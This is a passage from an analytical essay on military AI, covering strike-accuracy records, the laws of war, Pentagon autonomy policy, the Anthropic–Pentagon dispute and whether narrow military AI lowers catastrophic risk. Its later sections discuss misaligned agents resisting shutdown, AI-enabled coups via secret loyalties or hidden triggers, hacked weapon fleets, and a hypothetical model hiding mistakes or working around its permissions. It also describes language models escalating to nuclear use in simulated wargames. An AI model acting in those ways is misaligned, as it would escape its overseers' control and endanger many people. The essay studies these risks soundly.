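The last row does not show that AI made the bombing less accurate. The United States and Israel already had targeting software in the earlier campaigns, the counts come from different groups, and a bomb on a city kills more people than one on a desert radar site. A few strikes can also make up much of the total. If HRANA's figure included everyone who died at the school, those deaths were about a seventh of the total.

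### Records that would allow a comparison

"Accurate" can mean that the missile hit where its planners aimed, that the target was valid, or that few civilians died. At Minab the missiles were probably accurate only in the first sense. To measure all three, a force would need to keep these records for each target, including those that reviewers rejected:

- the source and date of the first nomination, and of every later check;
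- the software's output, with the model version, cut-off score and a saved copy of the data it used;
- the evidence each reviewer opened, the minutes spent, and any alert or objection with the reason for overriding it;
- the rules in force, the expected number of civilian deaths and the weapon options on the screen;
- what was really at the site and who died, as established by people outside the unit that approved the strike.

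The last item is the most expensive and the most important. Forces tend to investigate strikes that journalists or relatives complain about, which makes comparisons over time unreliable. Suppose 100 strikes go wrong in each of two campaigns, and investigators look into one strike in five during the first and one in 20 during the second. They will find about 20 wrong strikes in the first campaign and about five in the second, so the force will appear to have become four times as accurate even though it has not improved.

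A random sample avoids this. If investigators pick 300 of 13,000 strikes at random and find three invalid targets, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 30 to 380 wrong targets in the whole campaign. That range is wide, but the public currently knows much less.

Measuring the effect of AI takes more work. If 2% of targets are invalid without the software and 1% with it, a force needs about 2,300 fully investigated strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups also need to have similar targets. If staff use the software for airfields and leave apartment blocks to human analysts, the software will look better than it is.

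Maven reportedly supported almost all US strikes in Iran, so there are hardly any strikes without it to compare them with. To get a comparison, a force could give a random sample of target files, before any attack, to a second team that works without the software's recommendations. Investigators would then establish what was at each site, including the sites that only one team approved. The second review would also catch some wrong targets before they were struck, provided the two teams didn't start from the same out-of-date database.

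## What law and military policy require

The UN investigators who accused the United States of a war crime in Minab relied on rules that predate targeting software. Those rules bind the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack, whatever tools they use. Newer policies on autonomy cover only certain weapons, so they mostly don't apply to software such as Lavender or the Maven Smart System.

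### Three duties in every attack

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and Britain are parties to it. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but the treaty's three basic duties in attack are also customary law, which binds every state.

- **Distinction:** Forces may attack only fighters, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian, or that a school is just a school.
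- **Proportionality:** Forces may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The test is what a commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so the death toll alone doesn't settle whether an attack was lawful.
- **Precaution:** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

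None of these duties sets a minimum precision for a target list like Lavender's. Average precision would be the wrong test anyway, because the duty of distinction applies to each person. Suppose a list has 800 people who are each 98% likely to be militants and 200 who are each 58% likely. The list as a whole is 90% precise, but when an officer orders an attack on someone in the second group, there is a 42% chance that the person is not a militant. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status, but 42% is surely enough.

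Civil defence workers are generally civilians, even if Hamas employs them. If a program learns a definition of "Hamas" that includes them, it will lead to unlawful attacks more efficiently as it becomes more accurate, because greater accuracy doesn't correct the definition.

Proportionality is also hard to reconcile with a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant, which Israeli officers described and the military denies. A ceiling is lawful if staff still consider whether a smaller number of deaths would be excessive in each case. Killing 14 civilians to kill one junior militant can be excessive even with a limit of 15.

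For a targeting platform such as Maven, the duty to take feasible precautions matters most. "Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, and a commander might argue that longer checks weren't feasible at 1,000 targets a day. That argument is weak if the commander chose the pace and a few hundred more staff would have allowed several hours per target. It is stronger if the target is a mobile launcher about to fire. Users can also easily neglect the duty to choose the less harmful option if the platform ranks weapons without accounting for expected civilian harm.

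The pilot of a lock-on drone has to verify the target before handing over control, because calling off the attack later requires a working link. The law doesn't forbid weapons that can't be recalled, such as artillery shells, but a drone, unlike a shell, may switch to a different target after it is released. The pilot's precautions therefore include choosing how far from the target to lock on, and a distance that is reasonable over an empty field may be reckless in a village.

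### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each state party to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It doesn't have to publish the result or let outsiders check it. Only a minority of states are known to carry out these reviews systematically.

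A guidance module for an attack drone needs a review. One legal question is whether operators can direct the weapon at a specific target, so the reviewers should ask how often the tracker jumps to another object. If a software update lets the drone search for its own targets, the earlier approval shouldn't cover the new function.

Reviewers have more trouble with detectors, because the same model can perform acceptably in one place and terribly in another, as Maven's did in Afghanistan and the Philippines. A useful approval would therefore name the terrain, the types of target and the model version, and lapse when any of them changed. That is awkward for a force whose developers retrain models overnight, but the force could use a short standard test to approve minor updates quickly.

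Whether a target list needs a weapons review is disputed. Lavender causes no physical damage itself, and the Israeli military calls it a database. But a program that determines whom officers consider killing is arguably part of a method of warfare. CSIS similarly argues that the US military should treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Taken literally, that could subject maps and spreadsheets to weapons reviews. A narrower rule would cover software that nominates targets, ranks them or estimates civilian harm, because an error in any of these tasks can directly change who dies.

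### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's current public policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and any system that isn't a weapon. It requires a legal review of every weapon it covers. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

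The table applies those rules to systems like the ones used in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, as if the United States were buying them.

| System | Category under the directive | Senior approval needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that scores people as suspects | Not a weapon | No, the directive doesn't apply |
| Targeting platform that recommends weapons | Not a weapon | No, the directive doesn't apply |
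| Drone that locks on to a vehicle the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Air defence battery that fires at incoming missiles under supervision | Autonomous, defensive | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

Whether a drone counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. A drone is still semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is not a specific group, so a drone that attacks any tank of that model is autonomous.

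The exemption for defensive systems removes only the additional senior approval, and testing and legal review still apply. The exemption is understandable because a base under missile attack has seconds to respond. However, some of the clearest evidence the United States has of automation killing the wrong people comes from supervised air defence.

The directive doesn't define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that weapons must allow, but its other requirements give some idea of what the phrase involves:

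- The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or get further input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off.

- The services must certify that operators' training has prepared them to use that judgment.

These requirements are sensible, and some address the failures in the Patriot losses. They don't require a person to approve each target, and they set no minimum review time or maximum error rate. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. According to an official explanation quoted by Breaking Defense, the 2023 version "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

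The deputy defense secretary can waive senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2026 defence act includes a section called "Notification of waivers", according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Defense Department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.

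The directive may soon change. In June, President Trump ordered an update, due by September 3, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), but no new version was publicly known by early December. The memorandum also orders annual reviews of the directive. It requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but pushes agencies to adopt AI faster. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

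A Senate committee has proposed turning much of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its draft of the 2027 defence act would require a way for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. It would also prohibit using AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting. The records and the repository would be the most valuable additions, since investigators of a strike like Minab need that evidence. But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the testing office, which would have to check whether the weapons work against an adaptive enemy.

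### Geneva, November 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At a review conference from November 16 to 21, 2026, they gave an expert group two years to work out an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. Julien Thoni, the conference president, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states could regulate.

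Most states went into the conference wanting a binding agreement. In October, a resolution on the subject had won the votes of 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The United States and Russia were reluctant to accept binding limits, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as them. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, while the United States has generally preferred national policy and voluntary commitments.

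The Red Cross has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. It would ban those whose effects users can't adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it proposes human supervision and limits on the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. These rules might allow a drone that hunts artillery in an empty stretch of desert for 20 minutes, but they would ban one that hunts individual soldiers.

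Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the Geneva mandate "watered-down", which is fair. It does commit the parties to work on a text, but any single state can block the result under the consensus rule. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage some buyers and suppliers without binding the countries that matter most.

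Scope is a bigger problem for anyone worried about Lavender or Maven. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The usual definitions describe weapons that select and attack targets themselves. An instrument limited to those weapons would exclude software that recommends targets to a person, and probably also drones that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen. It could achieve its aims and still not cover most of the systems in current use.

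### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

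On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

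Anthropic said it was concerned that customers could use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In court, it argued that the government was punishing it for protected speech. The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful missions the military may carry out, and feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform a task the military considered authorised. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the department said it didn't intend to put Claude to either use Anthropic prohibited, so the dispute was mostly about who decides how the military may use the model.

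The Pentagon reasonably worries about depending on a tool that its maker could change during a war. That is a good reason to insist on control over updates or buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why a contractor shouldn't use Claude for non-military work. Notice & Comment, a law blog, points out that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used statute rather than ending the relationship through ordinary procurement.

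The courts have split because the government used two statutes and Anthropic challenged them separately. In California, a federal judge found over the summer that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, and called the government's supporting record "slim". On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" manipulation of Claude's design. At a hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, and one called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals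 court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Neither court had to decide whether using a language model in a fully autonomous weapon would be safe or lawful.

After this dispute, the terms companies set look like a weak limit on military use of AI. A government can replace a supplier that refuses, and the memorandum of June 2026 gives suppliers more to lose by refusing. It requires that no company be able to block or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

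These limits are also hard to enforce. A company that relies on a contract clause alone has to trust the customer to report what happens on classified networks. Building the limit into the model gives the customer a reason to call the model unreliable, as the Pentagon did here. As the court described them, the terms also didn't stop staff from using Claude to process surveillance of foreigners or to rank targets for a person to approve, so even full compliance would have left Claude's role in Maven unchanged.

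A supplier's refusal can still delay a use while the customer finds another model. This refusal also brought a contract clause into open court and probably helped put autonomous weapons on the Senate's agenda. But once other suppliers accept "any lawful use", the remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policies.

### Which harms the rules reach

| Rule | Operators' choices | Speed | Scale |
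| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law on attacks | Strong on paper: covers targets, weapons and expected civilian deaths | Requires feasible checks, without a minimum time | Weak: applies attack by attack |
| Article 36 review | Covers intended use, but not every later decision | Can attach conditions to use | Can limit the number in use, but rarely considers total harm |
| Directive 3000.09 | Training and controls for weapons | Limits on time and area for weapons; nothing for target lists | Testing may catch shared faults; no cap on attacks |
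| Senate draft | Records would expose careless decisions | Requires a way to intervene | Shared incident data could reveal repeated faults |
| Red Cross proposals | Would ban autonomous weapons that target people | Supervision and time limits | Direct limits, for autonomous weapons only |
| Anthropic's terms | Two prohibited uses | None | None |

The largest gap in the law concerns scale. Suppose a force attacks 1,000 targets a day, and 1% are civilian sites that its staff mistook for military ones after reasonable checks. The force would hit ten civilian sites a day, possibly without anyone breaking the law, because an honest and reasonable mistake generally isn't a violation. The duty of precaution should become stricter as the force learns about its mistakes, since a check that seemed adequate on the first day is harder to defend after 50 wrong strikes. But the force will learn about them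 only if someone investigates the strikes and tells the planners.

Speed is easier to regulate, even without a treaty. A commander could require an hour of human review for every target, and anyone who wanted more targets would then have to find more reviewers.

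## Whether keeping military AI narrow lowers catastrophic risk

An hour of review per target would prevent some wrong strikes, but people who study catastrophic risk worry about larger events, such as a nuclear war or a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Some of them argue for building limited tools instead of general agents. Military AI is a good test of that advice because most of it is still narrow. Keeping it narrow greatly reduces the danger from AI that pursues goals of its own, but does much less to stop people from misusing weapons that work as directed or losing control of a crisis.

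### The case for tools

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made an early version of the argument while criticising a charity that hoped to make superintelligent AI safe. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best ones for the driver to accept or ignore. Such a tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and shows the result, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Google Maps may rank a bad route first, but it has no reason to trick the driver into taking it, because it does not aim to get the driver onto that route.

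By this test, the software that ranks aircraft in the Maven Smart System is a tool, but a Patriot battery in automatic mode isn't, because it fires. Both are narrow, so a system can be narrow without being a tool.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) treats autonomy and generality as separate properties. He describes AI by its autonomy (how independently it acts), its generality (how many kinds of task it can handle) and its intelligence (how well it does them), and considers systems that are high in all three the most dangerous. The Patriot missile system in automatic mode has autonomy but almost no generality. Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI", whose risks he considers governable, like those of other powerful technologies. Tool AI doesn't have to be narrow, since his definition allows general-purpose models as long as people keep guaranteed control of them.

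In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) explains how limited systems might together do everything people want from a general agent, a model he calls comprehensive AI services. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for instance, has separate parts for vision, planning and speech. Developers can train, test and replace each part separately. A part that does anything outside its task is less efficient, so developers will tend to select against such behaviour. No part's task is to improve itself or to bring about some state of the world.

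Drexler also expects armed forces to divide decisions by speed. They will give AI control of tasks such as missile guidance, where a slow response can mean defeat. Leaders will keep strategic decisions, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, and leaders usually have time to choose. He points out that American planners have revised nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike.

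This division leaves out much of what armies now use AI for. Approving 1,000 targets a day is slower than guiding a missile and faster than planning strategy, and the time pressure comes largely from the pace commanders choose.

### A misaligned agent

A program can't seek power or resist being switched off unless it can plan to do so. A truck detector has no representation of its operators, so it can't plan to stop them from turning it off. A tracker can follow the wrong vehicle, but it can't copy itself to another computer or lie to an inspector. This is a strong argument for keeping military AI narrow, and it doesn't depend on anyone working out how to give AI good goals.

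The case for keeping military AI narrow is weaker when narrow parts are combined. Drexler warns that coupled services could develop risky behaviour resembling an agent's, because there is no sharp line between agents and other systems. Suppose a force retrains its suspect-scoring program every month on everyone its officers approved as a target. If they approve nearly everyone the program marks, it learns its own past mistakes as correct answers, and next month it marks more people who resemble those it wrongly marked before. From outside, the system would seem to be trying to enlarge its list, but no part of it would have that aim, and switching it off would still work, unlike with a real agent.

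Keeping military AI narrow also does not restrict civilian AI. A company might build a general agent that pursues unintended goals and is good at hacking. If that agent broke into a military network, it would find weapons that carry out commands from whoever controls them. Keeping military AI narrow therefore removes only the risk that the military itself builds such an agent.

### Wars that start by accident or cost too little

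Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons reduces the attacker's casualties in an offensive war, and therefore the political backlash at home. As a result, they argue, governments will start wars they would otherwise have avoided. The argument applies equally to narrow weapons, since a drone can replace a soldier without being a general agent.

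So far, though, drones have not replaced armies. They reportedly carry out about 95% of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, but both sides still need infantry to hold ground, and those soldiers die in large numbers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' argument fits a country that attacks from the air and does not intend to occupy territory.

A war that does its attacker little harm could still grow into one that does far more. Aguirre weighed this risk in an earlier essay, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, which set out the views of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In a simplified form of the calculation, *N* soldiers would die in a war fought by people, a nuclear war would kill *M* people, and using autonomous weapons instead of soldiers raises the chance of nuclear war by *d*. The switch saves *N* lives but causes *d* × *M* more deaths on average,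 so it increases the expected death toll whenever *d* is greater than *N*/*M*.

The essay estimates that a large nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people. If such a war would kill one billion (*M*) and the switch would save 50,000 soldiers (*N*), the switch would on average cause more deaths than it prevents if it raised the chance of nuclear war by more than 1 in 20,000. If it would save 500,000 soldiers, the threshold is 1 in 2,000.

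Any effect of autonomous weapons on nuclear risk is too small to measure, and even its direction is uncertain. After Iran shot down an uncrewed American aircraft in 2019, the lack of casualties helped to prevent a retaliatory strike. The calculation is good evidence that effects on nuclear risk could outweigh all the soldiers' lives saved, but it is not evidence that autonomous weapons raise that risk.

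Narrow AI could also make nuclear war more likely by working well. Some countries put nuclear missiles on trucks so that an enemy can't find them all. Finding the trucks is a very narrow task, and AI that did it well could let an enemy destroy more of them in a surprise attack. If a country has 100 launchers and its enemy can find and destroy 60% of them, 40 survive. If the enemy can destroy 95%, only five survive. A government that expects to have five left has more reason to fire early in a crisis, or to let junior officers fire without orders.

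Narrow components are easier to test individually, which should prevent some accidents. But narrowness doesn't slow down exchanges between automated defences reacting to each other. Drexler points out that in a large fleet, every vehicle can learn from one vehicle's mistake. If engineers fix each new error quickly, a given vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the first to encounter it. This works only if errors turn up one at a time, however. In the first minute of a war, 1,000 drones could all meet the same unfamiliar decoy before any engineer has seen it.

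### Mass killing with cheap drones

*Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* uses "weapon of mass destruction" to mean a weapon that lets one person kill a great many others without an army's help. Small drones that find and attack people by themselves might qualify, but guns and tanks don't, because killing more people with them takes more soldiers. The essay assumes that each drone costs $100, that half of them succeed, and that delivery doubles the cost. That comes to $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths, which is far cheaper than developing a nuclear weapon.

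The war in Ukraine suggests that the estimate of $400 per death is much too low, at least against soldiers. Ukraine allocated about €30 billion for drones in 2026. At $400 per death, that would be enough to kill at least 75 million people, but the whole war has killed hundreds of thousands. Real attack drones cost more, many of them attack vehicles, and many miss. Soldiers also jam them, shoot at them and hide under nets. Civilians in a city at peace have none of this protection, so the estimate may be less wrong for a surprise attack.

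*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* lists the conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk:

- general AI develops slowly compared with narrow AI and manufacturing;
- drones become very cheap, at less than $1 each;
- defences lag behind;
- armed forces around the world come to regard swarms as strategic weapons for killing civilians.

The paper concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. The conditions for such a threat are far from being met. Ukraine's attack drones cost hundreds of times the price those conditions require, and general models have been advancing quickly. Interceptor drones have also spread in response to attack drones, which is some evidence that defences adapt. But defenders have to protect every city, because an attacker can choose any of them. Even an attack that came nowhere near causing human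 extinction could do terrible damage.

A critic who replied to the Future of Life Institute essay noted that three years had passed since the institute's film about such drones without an attack like the one it depicted, even though the drones were said to be cheap and feasible. Six years later, there is still no publicly known massacre by an autonomous swarm. That should lower the estimate somewhat, but the reason may be a lack of motive rather than means, since states that want to kill large numbers of civilians already have bombs and artillery.

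Precision might also spare civilians. Programmers could set a weapon never to attack children or wounded people, which is impossible with an artillery shell. The essay accepts this but points out that the same ability would let someone select victims by ethnicity, language or a list of faces. It might also make leaders more willing to attack, because the buildings would survive and the attackers could tell themselves that the victims deserved it.

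The same critic argued that a hard moral choice in designing a weapon is no reason to reject the weapon, and that opponents have to show why its makers would choose badly. That is a fair demand, and evidence from Gaza partly meets it. Software that located individual suspects could have allowed the army to strike them away from their families. According to the officers who spoke to Abraham, the army used it to bomb suspects at home. One army's choices don't settle what others would do, but they show that precise targeting protects civilians only if commanders choose to use it for that purpose.

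Keeping the AI narrow barely reduces this risk, since recognising a person and flying towards them are both narrow tasks. Aguirre's main proposals in 2025 wouldn't reduce it much either. He wants hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A drone that runs a small network on a cheap chip would fall far below any such cap. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people fits the problem better.

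In slides about their paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that it would be best if nobody ever developed "killer robots", but they doubt that a full ban could win enough support. They note that banned weapons tend to be both inhumane and not very effective, while autonomous weapons are too useful to ban. They would instead limit autonomy and use such weapons to supplement human-operated forces, not replace them.

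### Taking power without soldiers

That last limit would also help prevent coups. Dictators and plotters have always needed others to carry out their orders, and soldiers often refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers with machines. It describes four ways military AI could do this, and narrowness affects each differently.

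| Path to a coup | With narrow weapons |
| --- | --- |
| The weapons' design makes them obey one leader, even against the law | Still possible, since a narrow weapon can't judge whether an order is legal |
| The developer builds in a secret loyalty | Much harder: a tracker can't pursue a hidden agenda, though someone could hide a trigger in its code |
| An outsider hacks many weapons at once | Still possible, especially if they share a flaw |
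| A company or leader secretly builds a private robot army | Harder, because people have to design, build and operate most of it |

Davidson and colleagues say their scenarios require AI far beyond what existed when they wrote, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Today's drones can threaten a parliament, but they can't guard prisoners, run a ministry or persuade a wavering general to join a coup.

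A small group can carry out a coup if everyone else stands aside. According to historical research, 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. If each person in a plot has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a plot of 60 has about a 5% chance of staying secret, while a plot of ten has about a 60% chance. Both figures are probably too low, because real plotters choose people they trust. But if drones running narrow AI let ten people do the work of 60, they would still remove much of the risk of betrayal.

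To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to seize power. Both rules make sense for narrow weapons too. Davidson and colleagues also want autonomous military systems to refuse illegal orders, even when a leader insists that the orders are legal. This conflicts with narrowness, because only a fairly general system could understand law and politics broadly enough to recognise an illegal order. A weapon that can refuse its commander might also do so for bad reasons. Anyone who wants military AI that never resists human control therefore has to rely on people, divided command and locked controls to stop a coup.

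### A general model in the same role

Whether narrow military AI is safer depends on the alternative. A common one in these debates is a language model that advises on strategy or makes the decisions itself. Researchers have tested such models in simulated crises.

In 2024, when models were much weaker, Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. In the game League and Dawson ran the same year, two nuclear powers avoided war.

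Such different results suggest that the scenario and the instructions matter a great deal. The games are also hard to interpret without people playing the same scenarios, because human players escalate too, as they did in RAND's game. A model trained on many thrillers may also produce escalation because it makes a good story. These studies are a good reason not to let a language model decide about nuclear weapons, but they are weak evidence about how often a model would start a war if officers only asked it for options.

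A general model could also prevent some accidents that a narrow one, such as a truck detector, can't. It might detect that a supposed military base has a playground, or that an approaching aircraft identified as a fighter is climbing along an airline route.

### Adding up the routes

Keeping military AI narrow lowers the total risk of catastrophe only if it reduces the risk from misaligned agents by more than it raises the other risks combined. The table gives invented figures for the chance, out of 1,000, that each route leads to a catastrophe over 20 years. The first row counts only cases in which military systems play a part.

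| Route | No military AI | Narrow AI | General agents, pessimist's figures | General agents, optimist's figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned agent | 0 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Accidental escalation | 10 | 14 | 16 | 8 |
| Mass killing with drones | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Seizure of power | 2 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 24 | 57 | 21 |

Someone who accepts the pessimist's figures should strongly prefer narrow AI, which cuts the total from 57 to 24. The optimist thinks general agents will mostly do as they are told and will have better judgement in a crisis. On the optimist's figures, keeping AI narrow lowers three of the risks by one each but raises the risk of accidental escalation by six, so the total rises from 21 to 24.

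On these numbers, narrow military AI nearly doubles the total risk compared with having no military AI, but one country can't make that choice for its rivals. A government that gives up its detectors while its enemy keeps theirs may be safer from its own accidents but more exposed to attack.

The sum also treats all four catastrophes as equally bad. A takeover by a misaligned agent might be permanent, while a country could recover from a coup. If a takeover counts ten times as much as the others, even the optimist's figures favour narrow AI, with a weighted total of 33 against 39. Much of the disagreement about narrowness is therefore about how likely and how permanent such a takeover would be, which can't be learned from studies of drones and target lists.

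### Whether narrow systems stay narrow

All of this assumes that armed forces can keep their AI narrow. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition pushes people to turn tools into agents.

Part of the argument is that as the software gets better, it becomes more tempting to cut the human checks to save time. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/*h* times as fast. In the invented Maven timings, people spend 25 of the 30 minutes on judgement. Making the software instantaneous would save only five minutes and make the process 1.2 times as fast, while removing the people would make it six times as fast.

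Gwern also points to "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The comparison only partly applies to targeting, because a chess game has a clear result. An army that doesn't investigate its strikes can't tell whether its reviewers were catching real errors, and may remove them anyway.

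The rest of the argument is about learning. A program that can act can also choose what to look at next. For example, a detector that steers its own camera can look more closely at a truck it is unsure about. Gwern reasons that, with enough data, an agent should do at least as well as a tool because it can always limit itself to giving advice.

These are good arguments that military AI will become more autonomous, and Ukraine's drones and the Patriot's automatic mode fit them. They are weaker arguments that it will become more general. A drone that chooses its own targets is still narrow if it can only fly and attack. A general model would probably make the drone heavier, slower and more expensive.

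The pressure to make systems more general is stronger at headquarters, where platforms such as Maven already contain a language model. Only its permissions keep such a model narrow, and changing them takes a software update that outsiders may never notice.

Karnofsky inadvertently described how a tool could become an agent. He suggested that a tool might gain more freedom to collect data by skipping particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. Each omission could be sensible by itself, but after enough of them the tool would be an agent. One reader commenting on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of his argument, wrote, "Tools can be used to build agents."

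Karnofsky considered the objection that people would race to build agents to gain power. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That is reasonable if the reckless party is a small company, but it doesn't help when the government is racing, because it would have to enforce those measures against itself.

Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about a hacked drone fleet may slow the change. Drexler expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, since giving it up brings growing risks for shrinking benefits. He is probably right about presidents and generals, but the analysts and lawyers below them are more likely to lose their roles first, and a leader in a hurry may be glad to do without those staff.

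Planning software will probably be the first military AI to stop being narrow, even though narrowness matters most there for keeping out agents with goals of their own. Cheap weapons will probably stay narrow the longest, but that is where narrowness does least to prevent misuse.

### Evidence that would change the answer

Some of the disagreement is about facts that governments could collect. People who favour narrow military AI should become less confident if:

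- general models reliably catch mistakes such as the one at Minab, in blind tests on old target files, and narrow software with human reviewers doesn't;
- general models refuse clearly unlawful orders more reliably than human crews do, without also refusing lawful ones;
- clashes between uncrewed systems become more common and a steady share of them still leads to deaths.

People who think narrowness makes little difference should reconsider if:

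- a general model in a military trial hides its mistakes, works around its permissions or interferes with an attempt to stop it, especially if it had passed earlier tests;
- armed forces keep the same written limits on their planning software through several years of war, which would count against the view that competition always erodes them;
- cheap defences stop most autonomous drones in realistic tests over a city, since that would shrink one of the largest risks that narrowness leaves in place.

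The permissions would be the easiest to check. An inspector could take the list of actions that a platform's language model may perform without approval and compare it with the list from a year earlier. If the list has grown, somebody should be able to say who approved each addition and what test it passed.
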